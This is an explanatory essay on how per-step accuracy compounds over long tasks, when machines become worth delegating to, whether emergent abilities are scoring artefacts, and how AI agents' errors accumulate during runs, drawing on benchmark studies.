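# Reliability thresholds and compounding errors: when smooth gains in accuracy make a technology suddenly useful

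## Accuracy, reliability and usefulness: the terms and the question

Reliability is the chance that a system gets through a whole stretch of work without failing, and it can be far lower than the system's accuracy on any single piece of that work. An AI assistant that gets each step right 99% of the time will answer 99 in 100 one-step questions correctly, but it will finish only about 37 in 100 jobs that need a hundred correct steps, because the chances multiply. If its accuracy on each step rises to 99.9%, people asking one-step questions will hardly notice, but about 90 in 100 of the hundred-step jobs will succeed.

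In a common story about new technology, a machine that reads cheques, takes dictation, translates or drives a car gets a little better every year but remains useless until one more small improvement, after which people start relying on it. The story may be true of only some technologies. Testing it requires defining "accurate", "reliable" and "useful", which are easy to confuse.

### Steps, tasks and failures

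A *step* is one action or decision within a task that someone can judge right or wrong, such as reading a digit off a cheque, transcribing a word or opening a file. *Per-step accuracy*, written p, is the chance that the system does one step correctly, 99% in the example. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how long language models can carry out a plan, counts a step as correct if it follows properly from the step before, even when that earlier step was wrong. For example, if a model adding up a column makes a mistake on line three, line four still counts as correct as long as the model adds it properly to the wrong total.

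The *task success rate* is the share of attempts in which the system completes the whole task acceptably, which is 37% for the hundred-step jobs. *Error compounding* is the fall in this rate as the number of steps grows. The 37% depends on two assumptions that Sinha and colleagues state for their own calculation: each step has the same chance of success whatever happened earlier, and the system never corrects a mistake. Engineers made the same kind of calculation long before language models. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, states that if a system's components are independent and all of them must work, the system's reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities.

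A success rate for the whole task does not show where in the task failures occur. The *hazard rate* shows this by giving the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. Suppose 1,000 attempts begin, 800 are still faultless after fifty steps, and 8 of those fail at step fifty-one. The hazard rate at that step is 8 in 800, or 1%, because the 200 attempts that failed earlier are excluded. NIST compares the rate to a speedometer reading, which applies to one instant and may be different at the next.

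The imaginary assistant has a hazard rate of 1% at every step, but a hazard rate can also change over time. According to IEEE's *Hazard Function*, the rate rises for machine parts that wear out and falls for a batch containing a few duds, because the duds fail early and leave the sound items. How the rate changes is disputed for AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, using tools, without a person directing each one. Ord (2025) proposed a constant rate as the simplest account in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* A year later, Ord replaced it with a falling rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

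Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that success rates on many different tasks cannot show whether the hazard changes during a task. For example, suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1% a minute and the other half a constant hazard of 10%. The pooled hazard starts at 5.5%. After twenty minutes, most of the hard tasks have failed and the survivors are mostly easy ones, so the pooled hazard is about 2.2%, even though the hazard of each task stayed the same.

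A *nine of reliability* is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, as when accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%. Each further nine adds fewer percentage points (9, then 0.9, then 0.09) but cuts failures by the same proportion. Jobs differ widely in how many nines they need. Ord mentions 80%, 99% and 99.9999% as success rates that useful work might require. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter standard from aviation, the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines if counted by the hour.

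Rabanser and colleagues also use "reliability" in a wider sense that includes whether a system behaves the same way twice, copes with altered conditions, can tell when it is likely to fail, and fails mildly when it does. This wider sense matters here because two systems with the same average accuracy can differ in usefulness. Suppose two assistants each succeed at 90% of a firm's tasks, but one always fails at the same tenth of them while the other fails at random. The firm can do that tenth by hand and give the first assistant the rest. It can't divide the work this way with the second assistant because it can't predict which tasks will fail.

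### Break-even accuracy

Whether a machine is worth using depends on what its errors cost, and on what the work costs without it. Let M be the cost of doing an item by hand, C the cost of checking the machine's version (including the time spent asking for it), F the cost of each machine error, and a the share of items the machine gets right. The user pays C every time and F in a fraction 1 − a of cases, so the machine pays when

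C + (1 − a)F < M.

Subtract C from both sides and divide by F, and the condition becomes 1 − a < (M − C)/F. The machine therefore pays above the *break-even accuracy*

a* = 1 − (M − C)/F.

Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to write a routine letter. Reading a machine's draft takes two minutes, and fixing a bad one takes another twelve. Then a* = 1 − (10 − 2)/12, or about 33%, so the clerk just about breaks even when two drafts in three are bad.

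The same clerk needs ten minutes to prepare a payment order. Nobody checks the machine's version, and a wrong payment takes 1,000 minutes, or roughly two working days, to undo. So a* = 1 − 10/1,000, or 99%. A machine that gets 98% of payments right takes twice as much time overall as preparing them all by hand.

| Share of items right | Letter: expected minutes (10 by hand) | Payment: expected minutes (10 by hand) |
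|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.6 | 800 |
| 33.3% | 10.0 | 667 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 100 |
| 99% | 2.1 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 2.0 | 1 |

Accuracy in the formula is measured on whatever the user hands over, so for a long job it is the task success rate. If the letter and the payment each take the assistant a hundred steps, 99% accuracy per step means it completes 37% of jobs correctly. That is just enough for the letters, but the payments need a 99% success rate, which requires about 99.99% accuracy per step.

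Some versions of this sum are already in use. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of language models on professional work, adds the model's time, an expert's reviewing time and, when the result is not good enough, the full time of doing the job by hand. That makes F equal to M, so the break-even accuracy simplifies to C/M. Mollick (2026), in *Management as AI superpower*, applies the same reasoning to a one-hour task that takes half an hour to check, and advises delegating it only if success is very likely. The break-even accuracy is 50%, but the advice is sensible because even at 60% the expected saving is only six minutes. If checking takes as long as doing the work, delegating loses time at any accuracy below 100% and only breaks even at 100%.

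F is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. *GDPval* acknowledges that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, so its calculation covers errors of the letter kind but not the payment kind. IEEE separates the rate of failure from its severity because a frequent failure may be tolerable and a rare one intolerable. One alternative to estimating F is to solve the formula for the value at which the machine stops being worthwhile. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does this for a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. Dividing 18 by 0.03 gives 600, so the tool is worthwhile if an error that slips through wastes less than 600 minutes, which readers who know their own trade can judge.

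The formula also understates the time handwork takes, because it assumes the clerk makes no errors. If the clerk sends one payment in 200 astray, and each error again adds 1,000 minutes, the average time by hand is 15 minutes per payment and the machine's break-even accuracy drops to 98.5%.

Users can sometimes choose whether to check. Suppose the clerk could check each payment in two minutes, catching every error and repairing it in twelve. Using the machine with checks would then save time from 33% accuracy upwards, as with the letters, and skipping the check would save more time only above about 99.8%. Real checks miss some errors, and Lijo models this. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it gets through, the first minute of checking saves time overall only when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 divided by 590). So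 a machine can have two thresholds a long way apart, one where people start using it and another where they stop checking its work.

### Three things called a jump

When people say that a technology suddenly became useful, they may mean that its usefulness rises steeply with accuracy. When per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, the hundred-step job's chance of success goes from 37% to 90%. In the payment example, the machine saves no time at 99% accuracy but saves nine minutes out of ten at 99.9%. Part of this steepness comes from the choice of axis. On an axis that counts nines of reliability, the rise from 99% to 99.9% takes up as much room as the rise from 90% to 99%.

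They may instead mean that something changed fast in calendar time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, measures such changes by how many years of progress at the earlier rate they represent. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a quantity that stands at 600 units and is growing by two a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That is a hundred years' worth of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years. Success can rise steeply with accuracy without rising fast in calendar time. If engineers need ten years to get from 99% to 99.9% per step, success on the hundred-step job rises by about five points a year on average, which is slow enough for people to follow. If they need six months, the same rise will feel like a jump.

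An abrupt change can also be easier to predict than a smooth one. The online post *continuous takeoff is a bad name* points out that a smooth S-shaped curve is notoriously hard to extrapolate before its bend, while a staircase with regular steps is easy to predict after the first few.

The remaining possibility is that a decision changed abruptly. A firm either hands the payments to the machine or keeps them with the clerk. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show why the choice tends to be all or nothing. In their model, a worker chooses how often to delegate a task, and the gain or loss is proportional to that frequency. The worker therefore does best to delegate every time if delegating brings a gain and never if it brings a loss, so a tiny change in ability can switch the best choice from never to always.

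Switching from the clerk to the machine need not bring a sudden gain, though. At the break-even point, a*, the machine saves no time over the clerk, so a firm that switches there gains nothing at first. The saving then grows as accuracy rises, reaching five minutes a payment at 99.5% and nine at 99.9%. On a graph of benefit against accuracy, the line for this firm is flat at zero up to a*, then rises without a jump, very steeply for the payments and gently for the letters.

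Usefulness can change abruptly when the person who decides whether to use a technology bears only part of the loss from its errors. Huang and colleagues build their model around this split between workers and the institutions that employ them. Suppose a wrong payment wastes 1,000 minutes, of which the clerk bears only 100. The clerk then breaks even at 90% accuracy. At that point, the average time the firm and the clerk together lose on each payment rises from ten minutes to 100, so usefulness falls suddenly.

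AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses boats to illustrate the case for expecting upward jumps. Boats may improve steadily, but at some point one can reach the next island. The same page offers a reply. If crossing a threshold would be very valuable, people will put effort into crossing it until the extra cost offsets most of the gain, so the buyer gets something much better but also much more expensive. This reply is theoretical, and it assumes that developers can see the threshold coming and can improve accuracy by spending more, neither of which is guaranteed.

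The question is whether we should expect usefulness, unlike accuracy, to jump, and in which of these senses. Answering it for cheque readers, speech recognisers, translation systems, self-driving cars or AI agents requires knowing how accurate the system was from year to year on the job people wanted done, what its errors and supervision cost, and when people changed what they did. A sudden rise in use is weak evidence on its own, because the threshold can move while accuracy stays the same. If the clerk's bank found a way to recall wrong payments, so that each took up 100 minutes instead of 1,000, the break-even accuracy would fall from 99% to 90%, and a machine with 95% accuracy would become worth using without improving.

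## How small gains per step multiply over a long task

An assistant that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of hundred-step jobs, because each step multiplies its chance of success by 0.99. For a job of n steps at per-step accuracy p, the success rate is pⁿ, provided that steps succeed or fail independently and any error ruins the job for good.

| Per-step accuracy | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
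|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In the hundred-step column, the assistant goes from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding as its per-step accuracy rises by less than five percentage points. The same numbers recur along the diagonals because success depends almost entirely on the average number of errors the job would contain, which is the number of steps times the error rate per step. A hundred steps at 99% accuracy and a thousand steps at 99.9% both contain one error on average, and both succeed about 37% of the time.

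Real systems break both assumptions, so they can do better or worse than the baseline pⁿ. If the 99% assistant made all its errors in one job out of a hundred, getting every step of that job wrong, it would still average 99% per step but would complete 99 of the hundred jobs instead of 37. A system that notices and repairs its mistakes also does better than pⁿ. Others do worse than their accuracy on the first step would suggest, because a model's earlier mistakes can make further ones more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found in experiments.

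### The longest task a system can finish

The same formula gives the length of task that a system can complete at a chosen success rate s. Set pᴴ = s, take logarithms of both sides to get H ln p = ln s, and divide:

H = ln s / ln p.

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length. For a 50% success rate, it is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Raising the required success rate shortens the horizon by the same factor at any accuracy. Going from 50% to 99% makes it 69 times shorter, so an assistant with 99.9% accuracy, which completes 693 steps half the time, can complete only about ten steps 99% of the time.

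H climbs steeply because, when p is close to 1, ln p is almost exactly −(1 − p), so H at a 50% success rate is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. The effect of an improvement therefore depends on the proportion of errors it removes. Going from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of them and lengthens the horizon from 6.6 steps to 7.3. Going from 98% to 99% removes half of them and lengthens the horizon from 34 steps to 69. Each extra point of accuracy adds steps in proportion to 1/(1 − p)², so a point adds about a hundred times as many steps at 99% as at 90%.

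The horizon rises with accuracy along a hyperbola, and where the curve seems to turn upwards depends on how much of it the graph includes. Sinha and colleagues point to sharp growth beyond about 80% accuracy, but nothing special happens there, and the horizon at that point is only about three steps. Each added nine of accuracy, such as going from 90% to 99%, multiplies the horizon by about ten.

Their more useful point is that slowing gains on short tests can hide steady progress on long tasks. If a system's horizon starts at one step and doubles six times, its per-step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. On a test of one-step questions, the gains shrink from 21 points to about one, so the system appears to be stalling even though it has gone from one-step tasks to 64-step tasks.

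### The same rise in calendar time

To find out how long the rise in success rate takes, suppose that the error rate per step, ε = 1 − p, halves every T months. For small ε, the success rate (1 − ε)ⁿ is very close to exp(−nε). Halving ε halves the exponent, so the new success rate is the square root of the old one. A task that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed 32% of the time after one halving, then 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%. It passes 90% between the fourth halving and the fifth.

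For the exact figure, solve exp(−nε) for each end of the rise:

- at 10% success, nε = ln 10 = 2.303
- at 90% success, nε = −ln 0.9 = 0.105

The error rate has to fall by a factor of 2.303/0.105, or 21.9, which takes log₂ 21.9 = 4.45 halvings. The number of steps cancels out, so the answer is the same for a hundred steps or a million.

A task with twice as many steps requires half the error rate per step for the same chance of success, so a system reaches each level of success T months later, where T is the time its error rate takes to halve. The table shows this for a system that starts with a 10% error rate per step and halves it every seven months.

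| Steps in the task | Month it reaches 10% success | Month it reaches 50% | Month it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 27 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 50 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 61 | 73 | 92 |

Each row takes 31 months (4.45 × 7) to go from 10% to 90% success, but longer tasks rise more steeply when success is plotted against accuracy. The hundred-step task goes from 10% to 90% as per-step accuracy rises from 97.7% to 99.9%. The thousand-step task does so as accuracy rises from 99.77% to 99.99%, a range ten times narrower.

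The seven-month figure was measured for a slightly different quantity. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. They found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If longer tasks simply contain proportionally more steps, doubling the horizon is equivalent to halving the error rate, so T = 7.

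The pace may well be faster now. Ziegler and colleagues already thought the trend might have accelerated in 2024. In a later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. With T = 3.6 months, the rise takes 4.45 × 3.6, or about 16 months.

The success rate rises fastest when the task succeeds 37% of the time. At that point, it gains 3.6 points a month if T is seven months and about seven points a month if T is 3.6 months. Someone who used the system every week would see steady improvement, but a firm that tried it once a year could see success jump from 10% in one trial to 50% in the next if T is seven months, or to 80% if T is 3.6 months.

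Compounding over many steps slows the rise from 10% to 90% success. For a single-step task, that rise requires a ninefold cut in the error rate, which takes 3.2 halvings, or 22 months when the halving time T is seven months. The long task takes 31 months. A sudden jump in calendar time therefore needs another source of speed, such as an invention that removes most errors at once.

Two tasks of the same length can also become worth handing over at very different times. The routine letter in the earlier example broke even at a success rate of about 33% and the unchecked payment at 99%. If both take a hundred steps, the error rate per step has to fall about 109-fold between the first threshold and the second. That is 6.8 halvings, which would take nearly four years if the error rate halves every seven months, or about two years if it halves every 3.6 months.

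All these durations assume that the halving continues. Some errors may never go away, for instance because one instruction in 10,000 is ambiguous and the system guesses wrong. A thousand-step task would then level off at 90% success and a ten-thousand-step task at 37%, however good the system became at everything else.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Researchers found the same steep curves when they plotted language models' test scores against the models' size. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei calls an ability "emergent" if small language models lack it and large ones have it, and argues that such abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from the small models. In an example from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got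 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Much of this surge could come from multiplying the chances of getting each digit right. If each answer has three digits, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, the three scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy on whole answers rises by about 6 points per doubling of model size at first and 19 later. Per-digit accuracy rises by 19 points per doubling at first and 13 later, so it does not show the same late acceleration.

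*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed this explanation for emergent abilities in general. It argues that a model's accuracy on each token (the small pieces of text it reads and writes) improves smoothly with size, and that researchers create the jump by giving credit only when every token is right.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, scores on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. The improvement became smooth when the same answers were rescored by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer.

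More test questions also helped. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions, which makes it look incapable. With enough questions, every model in the family scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as expected from pⁿ.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent in an earlier hand count appeared under just two scores, exact match with the target text and multiple-choice grade. The researchers then took networks that classify handwritten characters, whose accuracy improved smoothly with size. When they gave credit only if a network classified every character in a set correctly, an "emergent" ability appeared. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore enough to produce such a curve, though this doesn't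 prove that it produced all the others.

One reply is that people often want the whole answer. Wei argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, offers the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post adds that a long chain of reasoning needs every step to be right, since one mistake can make the later steps wrong.

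Partial credit can also score a badly wrong answer as nearly right. Berti and colleagues point out that a model answering 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is only one token away from the correct 9724 but off by 7,000, which would be a disastrous error in the clerk's payment orders.

This reply seems right, and most of the original argument still holds. The steep rise in success is real for anyone who needs the whole task done, but it isn't evidence that anything abrupt happened inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some emergent abilities may be genuine and that the best way to score a model depends on what people want.

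In principle, even a tiny success rate gives plenty of warning of the rise. By the square-root rule, a task that succeeds 0.1% of the time will succeed 42% of the time once the error rate per step has halved three times. But at the time of writing, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth scores could predict all-or-nothing ones. Windows on Theory suggests that prediction may be hard because, before a system has solved a complex task, people may not know how to break it into simpler parts whose accuracy they can forecast.

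### When a single step improves abruptly

Both the calendar calculation and the mirage argument assume that accuracy on a single step improves smoothly. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes testing this by scoring the same models with both an all-or-nothing measure and a continuous one, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The test uses the continuous curve from smaller models to predict where the all-or-nothing score will jump. If the continuous score jumps too, all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation.

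Each question on a multiple-choice test is a single step, so compounding errors can't explain a sudden jump in scores. The jump can still be an artefact of the scoring, because a model that gives the right option 24% probability and a wrong one 26% gets no credit, while a slight shift between them earns full marks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether this explains the jumps on two such exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It doesn't seem to, because the probability of the correct option began to rise sharply at the same point as the scores. Both rose only once the model's loss, its average error in predicting text during training, fell below a certain level.

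In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism for some abrupt gains. They followed small language models through training, with ten runs at each size that differed only in their random starting point. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped between two saved versions of the model.

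At the same moment, parts of the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version recovered most of the missing ability. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. These results show that single-step accuracy can jump, but they cover narrow skills in models of at most 410 million parameters, so they don't establish that whole occupations will be automated this suddenly.

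Chance also affects whether performance appears to jump as models get larger. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers longer than any in their training data. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned to do this and those that had not, and the split remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous score. The share of models that succeeded mostly grew gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise by chance.

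That helps reconcile these findings with a large study by Sun and Wang, which Berti and colleagues describe. The study tested 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. Individual models can acquire a skill abruptly while the average over thousands of models and many questions changes gradually. For a task that depends on one such skill, the 31-month or 16-month rise is a poor guide, because the error rate on the critical step may fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero from one model to the next.

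## How AI agents' errors build up during a run

The formula pⁿ assumes that an assistant is as likely to get the hundredth step right as the first. This is hard to test on real jobs because later steps are often harder, so accuracy could fall because the assistant is getting worse or because the work is getting harder. A clean test needs a task whose steps are all equally hard and can be marked one at a time.

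### A task made of identical steps

Sinha and colleagues built such a task from a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The model can see the dictionary throughout. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. The model needs no outside knowledge, and it doesn't have to plan because the word it receives determines which number to add.

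The researchers first tested seven open models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would have had no mistakes by then. Half the runs would contain a mistake by turn 15 if accuracy were constant at about 95.5% per turn, which is well below the model's first-turn accuracy.

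When models did only the lookup or only the addition, with no running total to carry, they stayed almost perfect over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they added supplied numbers to a running total, and faster when they did the full task.

The decline had two likely causes. Models may handle a conversation less well as it gets longer, or their own mistakes, which stay in the conversation, may lead to more. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they put in more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

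Larger models overcame only one of these problems. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake.

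Self-conditioning can't explain why half the runs had failed by turn 15, though, because a run counted as failed at its first mistake, and until then the conversation contained no mistake to copy. When a single error ruins a job, only the hazard rate before the first error matters.

Self-conditioning matters for jobs that can be salvaged after an error. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of steps wrong until its first mistake and 10% wrong afterwards. It will finish 37% of hundred-step jobs without error, the same as an assistant with a steady 1% error rate. But if its first mistake comes at step 50, it will make about five more by the end, while the steady assistant would typically make at most one more. Its failed jobs therefore take more work to repair, which raises F in the break-even formula.

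These experiments involved only conversation, but an agent's errors also change the world. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, there is an error in its history and another in the bank account. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the two and finds that deleting only the error in the history can do harm.

A related effect does appear in agents built on small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely a model was to write a particular tool call before trying it, and again once the record showed that the call had failed. In at least 90% of the cases tested, the recorded failure made the model more likely to write the same call again. Most of the effect (83%) came from having the text of the call in the record, whether or not the record showed that it had failed, so the models were mainly copying text from the record.

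Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that another team had annotated. They estimate that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (text-based household tasks). They judged the runs by hand, and acknowledge that whether a step in such tasks was correct is often debatable.

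### Models that reason before answering

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, seem largely unaffected by self-conditioning. When Sinha and colleagues switched thinking on in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewards correct answers, so they depend less on continuing the text in front of them. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without it. Merely asking the Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. The thinking models in this experiment all came from one family, so others may behave differently.

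Thinking also allowed models to do far more steps in a single reply. The researchers gave each model a whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list that it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six words. The thinking models did much better:

| Model (2025) | Longest list | Accuracy per step, if constant |
|---|---|---|
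| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column comes from solving pⁿ = 0.8 for p. GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet could, though its accuracy per step was only about 0.04 percentage points higher. These are 2025 results, and newer models have since replaced all four.

The assumption of constant accuracy in that column is probably wrong, even for thinking models. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, to repeat one simple operation many times without tools. In one task, the model had to move every letter of a string one place along the alphabet. Scores stayed almost perfect up to a certain length, then collapsed. The results did not fit pⁿ for any of the 19 combinations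 of model and task analysed.

Suppose a model gets half of all 100-letter strings right. Under the pⁿ formula, it should get 71% of 50-letter strings and 25% of 200-letter strings right. Hou and colleagues fitted several steeper curves, including one in which the error rate per letter grows by a fixed percentage with each letter added to the string. At 2%, which is within the range they found, the model would get 88% of the 50-letter strings and almost none of the 200-letter strings right.

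This doesn't show that errors build up as the model works through a string. Hou and colleagues compared whole strings of different lengths, so the model could have been less accurate on the long ones from the first letter.

### Longer tasks or harder tasks

The same problem affects studies of agents doing realistic work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave 396 tasks to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model tried each task three times with each of two control programs, producing 23,392 completed runs. The table shows the average results with the simpler program, grouped by how long the task would take a person. Partial credit is the weighted share of subtasks completed.

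| Human time | Full success | Partial credit: software | Partial credit: web research | Partial credit: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than pⁿ predicts, where p is the success rate on short tasks and n is the number of short tasks that a longer one is equivalent to. They treat a task of 30–120 minutes as equivalent to about four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33% for the longer tasks, but the model succeeded on only 22%.

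Their other results give this argument little support. Of the ten models, only one other, GLM-4.5 Air, scored below the same calculation's prediction, and only by two points. Mistral 24B scored 63%, while the formula predicts 30%. The multiplier of four is also doubtful, because tasks that take a person at least 30 minutes are at least six times as long as tasks that take up to five minutes. With a multiplier of six, none of the ten models scored below its prediction.

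The evidence that errors build up is stronger for tasks of 5–30 minutes, which the study treats as two short tasks. If a model completes a short task with probability p, its predicted success rate on these longer ones is p². Five models fell short of that prediction by more than a percentage point, most clearly Mistral Nemo, which succeeded on 12% against a predicted 29%. But average success levelled off on even longer tasks, whereas the shortfall should have grown if errors were building up with length.

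The kind of work explains some of this pattern. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight actions from an agent, while software tasks that take a person just as long needed 15 to 25. The time a person needs for a task is therefore a poor measure of how many steps an agent will take.

Longer tasks also seem to have been harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that errors lead to more errors, but a run that fails on its first subtask has had less time for errors to build up. Some of the decline may also come from a limit that stopped any run after 120,000 input tokens, which long tasks are more likely to reach.

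The study included no proprietary models, and the two Qwen3 models ran without extended thinking. The three strongest models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, still completed about 80% of the longest tasks.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) kept the difficulty of each step more constant. In one of the study's four task types, an agent follows a hidden chain of nodes. Inspecting a node reveals the next one, so the agent repeats the same action and can't plan ahead. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of every two-step and four-step chain, 87% of eight-step chains and 13% of sixteen-step chains. If the error rate per step were constant, 87% at eight steps would mean 76% at sixteen. All the scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen attempts for each, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance.

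Mittal also pooled the long runs across models and tasks. Average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and agents that had gone wrong rarely recovered. This seems to be direct evidence of a rising error rate only if each step is marked against the one before, as Sinha and colleagues do. In another task, the agent tracks several account balances, and marking each step against the true balance would count one early mistake many times.

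*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how a single error can make later steps wrong. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had to number each record in a ledger. Partway through, Serval changed one number in the model's history to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, so its later counts were wrong even though each followed correctly from the one before.

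There are other reasons for caution in Mittal's study. A constant error rate gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general rise in the error rate. Mittal's projections for other benchmarks are also unreliable. They put success on eight-step tasks at 42%, but they start from an average step accuracy of 0.61, which gives 2% over eight steps. The models tested were well behind the frontier. The three proprietary ones, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were all small and cheap.

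The work can get harder even when every step looks the same. Serval's model had to number the records, add two numbers in each, and flag any record it had seen before. Over 400 steps, its error rate at spotting repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It never lost count unless someone interfered, and its error rate on the sums stayed near 0.4%.

The model made more errors late in the run, partly because some repeats were harder to spot. These were records that came back after 150 or 300 steps, which could only happen late. When a record came back after five or forty steps, the model was no more likely to miss it late in the run than early on. The rest of the extra errors were new records that the model wrongly flagged as repeats, perhaps because it had more old records to confuse them with.

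### Newer agents and uneven runs

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 347 chains of two to four existing computer tasks, such as editing a file. When GPT 5.5 received the tasks one at a time, it completed 63% of the tasks but only 31% of the chains. Multiplying the chances of success is enough to explain this gap. If each task had an independent 63% chance of success, GPT 5.5 would complete about 27% of the chains, which is within the study's margin of error of the observed 31%.

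Completion rates didn't fall steadily as chains got longer. When GPT 5.5 received all the tasks in one prompt, it completed 24% of two-task chains, 4% of three-task chains and 13% of four-task chains. Siu and colleagues don't treat length as a measure of difficulty, because the chains contained different tasks and each model tried each chain only once.

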